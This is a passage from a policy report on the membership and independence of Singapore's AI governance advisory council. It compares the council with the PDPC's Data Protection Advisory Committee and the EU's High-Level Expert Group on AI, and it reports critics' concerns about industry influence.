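Mark Findlay, a researcher at Singapore Management University, made a broader complaint at a roundtable with Yeong. *Asian Dialogue on AI Governance*, the report of the event published by the university's Centre for AI and Data Governance (CAIDG), summarises his view that regulators were more interested in economic innovation than in safety or prudence. Findlay also suggested that the law might be "becoming a mask". He was speaking about regulators in general, but CAIDG itself grew out of the research programme that IMDA had set up to support the Council.

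More recently, *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, an article in the American policy magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, questioned whether the country's approach could deal with serious risks to safety and security. That doubt concerns the policy as a whole. Few people seem to have argued in print for or against the Council's membership, so most of the case on either side has to be drawn from arguments about broader questions.

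Shameek Kundu's later job running IMDA's AI Verify Foundation adds to the worry about independence. Members who can hope for a job with the agency they advise have a reason to be tactful, though IMDA may simply have wanted someone with his experience of testing AI. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected anything Kundu said, and his appointment cannot explain the Model Framework, because there is no evidence that he was on the Council when the PDPC wrote it.

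By 2024, the AI Verify Foundation had given companies another way to influence official guidance. They could help write the government's papers without having anyone on the Council. The Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) refers to an earlier discussion paper that the Foundation published jointly with IMDA and Aicadium, the AI company linked to Temasek.

### Two other advisory bodies

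The PDPC had a different kind of committee for personal data law, the Data Protection Advisory Committee. According to PDPC's *Advisory Committee*, the 2021 to 2022 committee had a chairman and eighteen members, appointed under the Personal Data Protection Act to advise the PDPC on reviewing and administering the data protection framework. The table compares the committee's members with the Council's, leaving out both chairmen and counting each person once, by main post.

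| Main post | The Council, 2018 | Data Protection Advisory Committee, 2021–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 8 | 7 |
| Business association | 0 | 2 |
| Consumer association | 0 | 1 |
| Trade union | 0 | 2 |
| Social service body | 0 | 1 |
| University | 1 | 1 |
| Government or other public body | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **10** | **18** |

PDPC's *Profiles of Advisory Committee Members* identifies the consumer member as Lim Biow Chuan, president of the Consumers Association of Singapore. The union members were K Thanaletchimi, president of the Healthcare Services Employees' Union, and Patrick Tay, an assistant secretary-general of NTUC. Charmaine Leung came from the National Council of Social Service. Lim and Tay were also members of Parliament, so they did not speak only for consumers and workers, but both held posts in organisations that existed to serve those groups.

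Businesses were also well represented on this committee. They held half the seats, counting the two associations, and one of the company members was the chief executive of UCARE.AI, the start-up in the Model Framework's case study. The main difference from the Council is that consumers and workers also had some seats. The PDPC evidently knew how to find such members, at least by 2021, so their absence from the Council looks like a choice. The committee dealt with a binding law that covered almost every organisation in the country, which may have made officials more careful to balance its membership. The comparison doesn't show whether the wider membership led to different advice.

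The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, also appointed in June 2018, is a closer match in subject. It had 52 members from industry, universities and civil society, including one from BEUC, the European consumer organisation. Its 2019 ethics guidelines were still voluntary, like Singapore's, so including civil society was evidently not enough to make an advisory group's guidance binding. The EU's binding AI law came later, through the ordinary legislative process.

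Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who belonged to the European Commission's expert group on AI, wrote in Der Tagesspiegel in 2019 that industry had too much weight in the group. He said other members had pressed for softer wording in a list of "red lines", uses of AI that he thought Europe should rule out. No member of Singapore's Council is known to have published a comparable account of its discussions.
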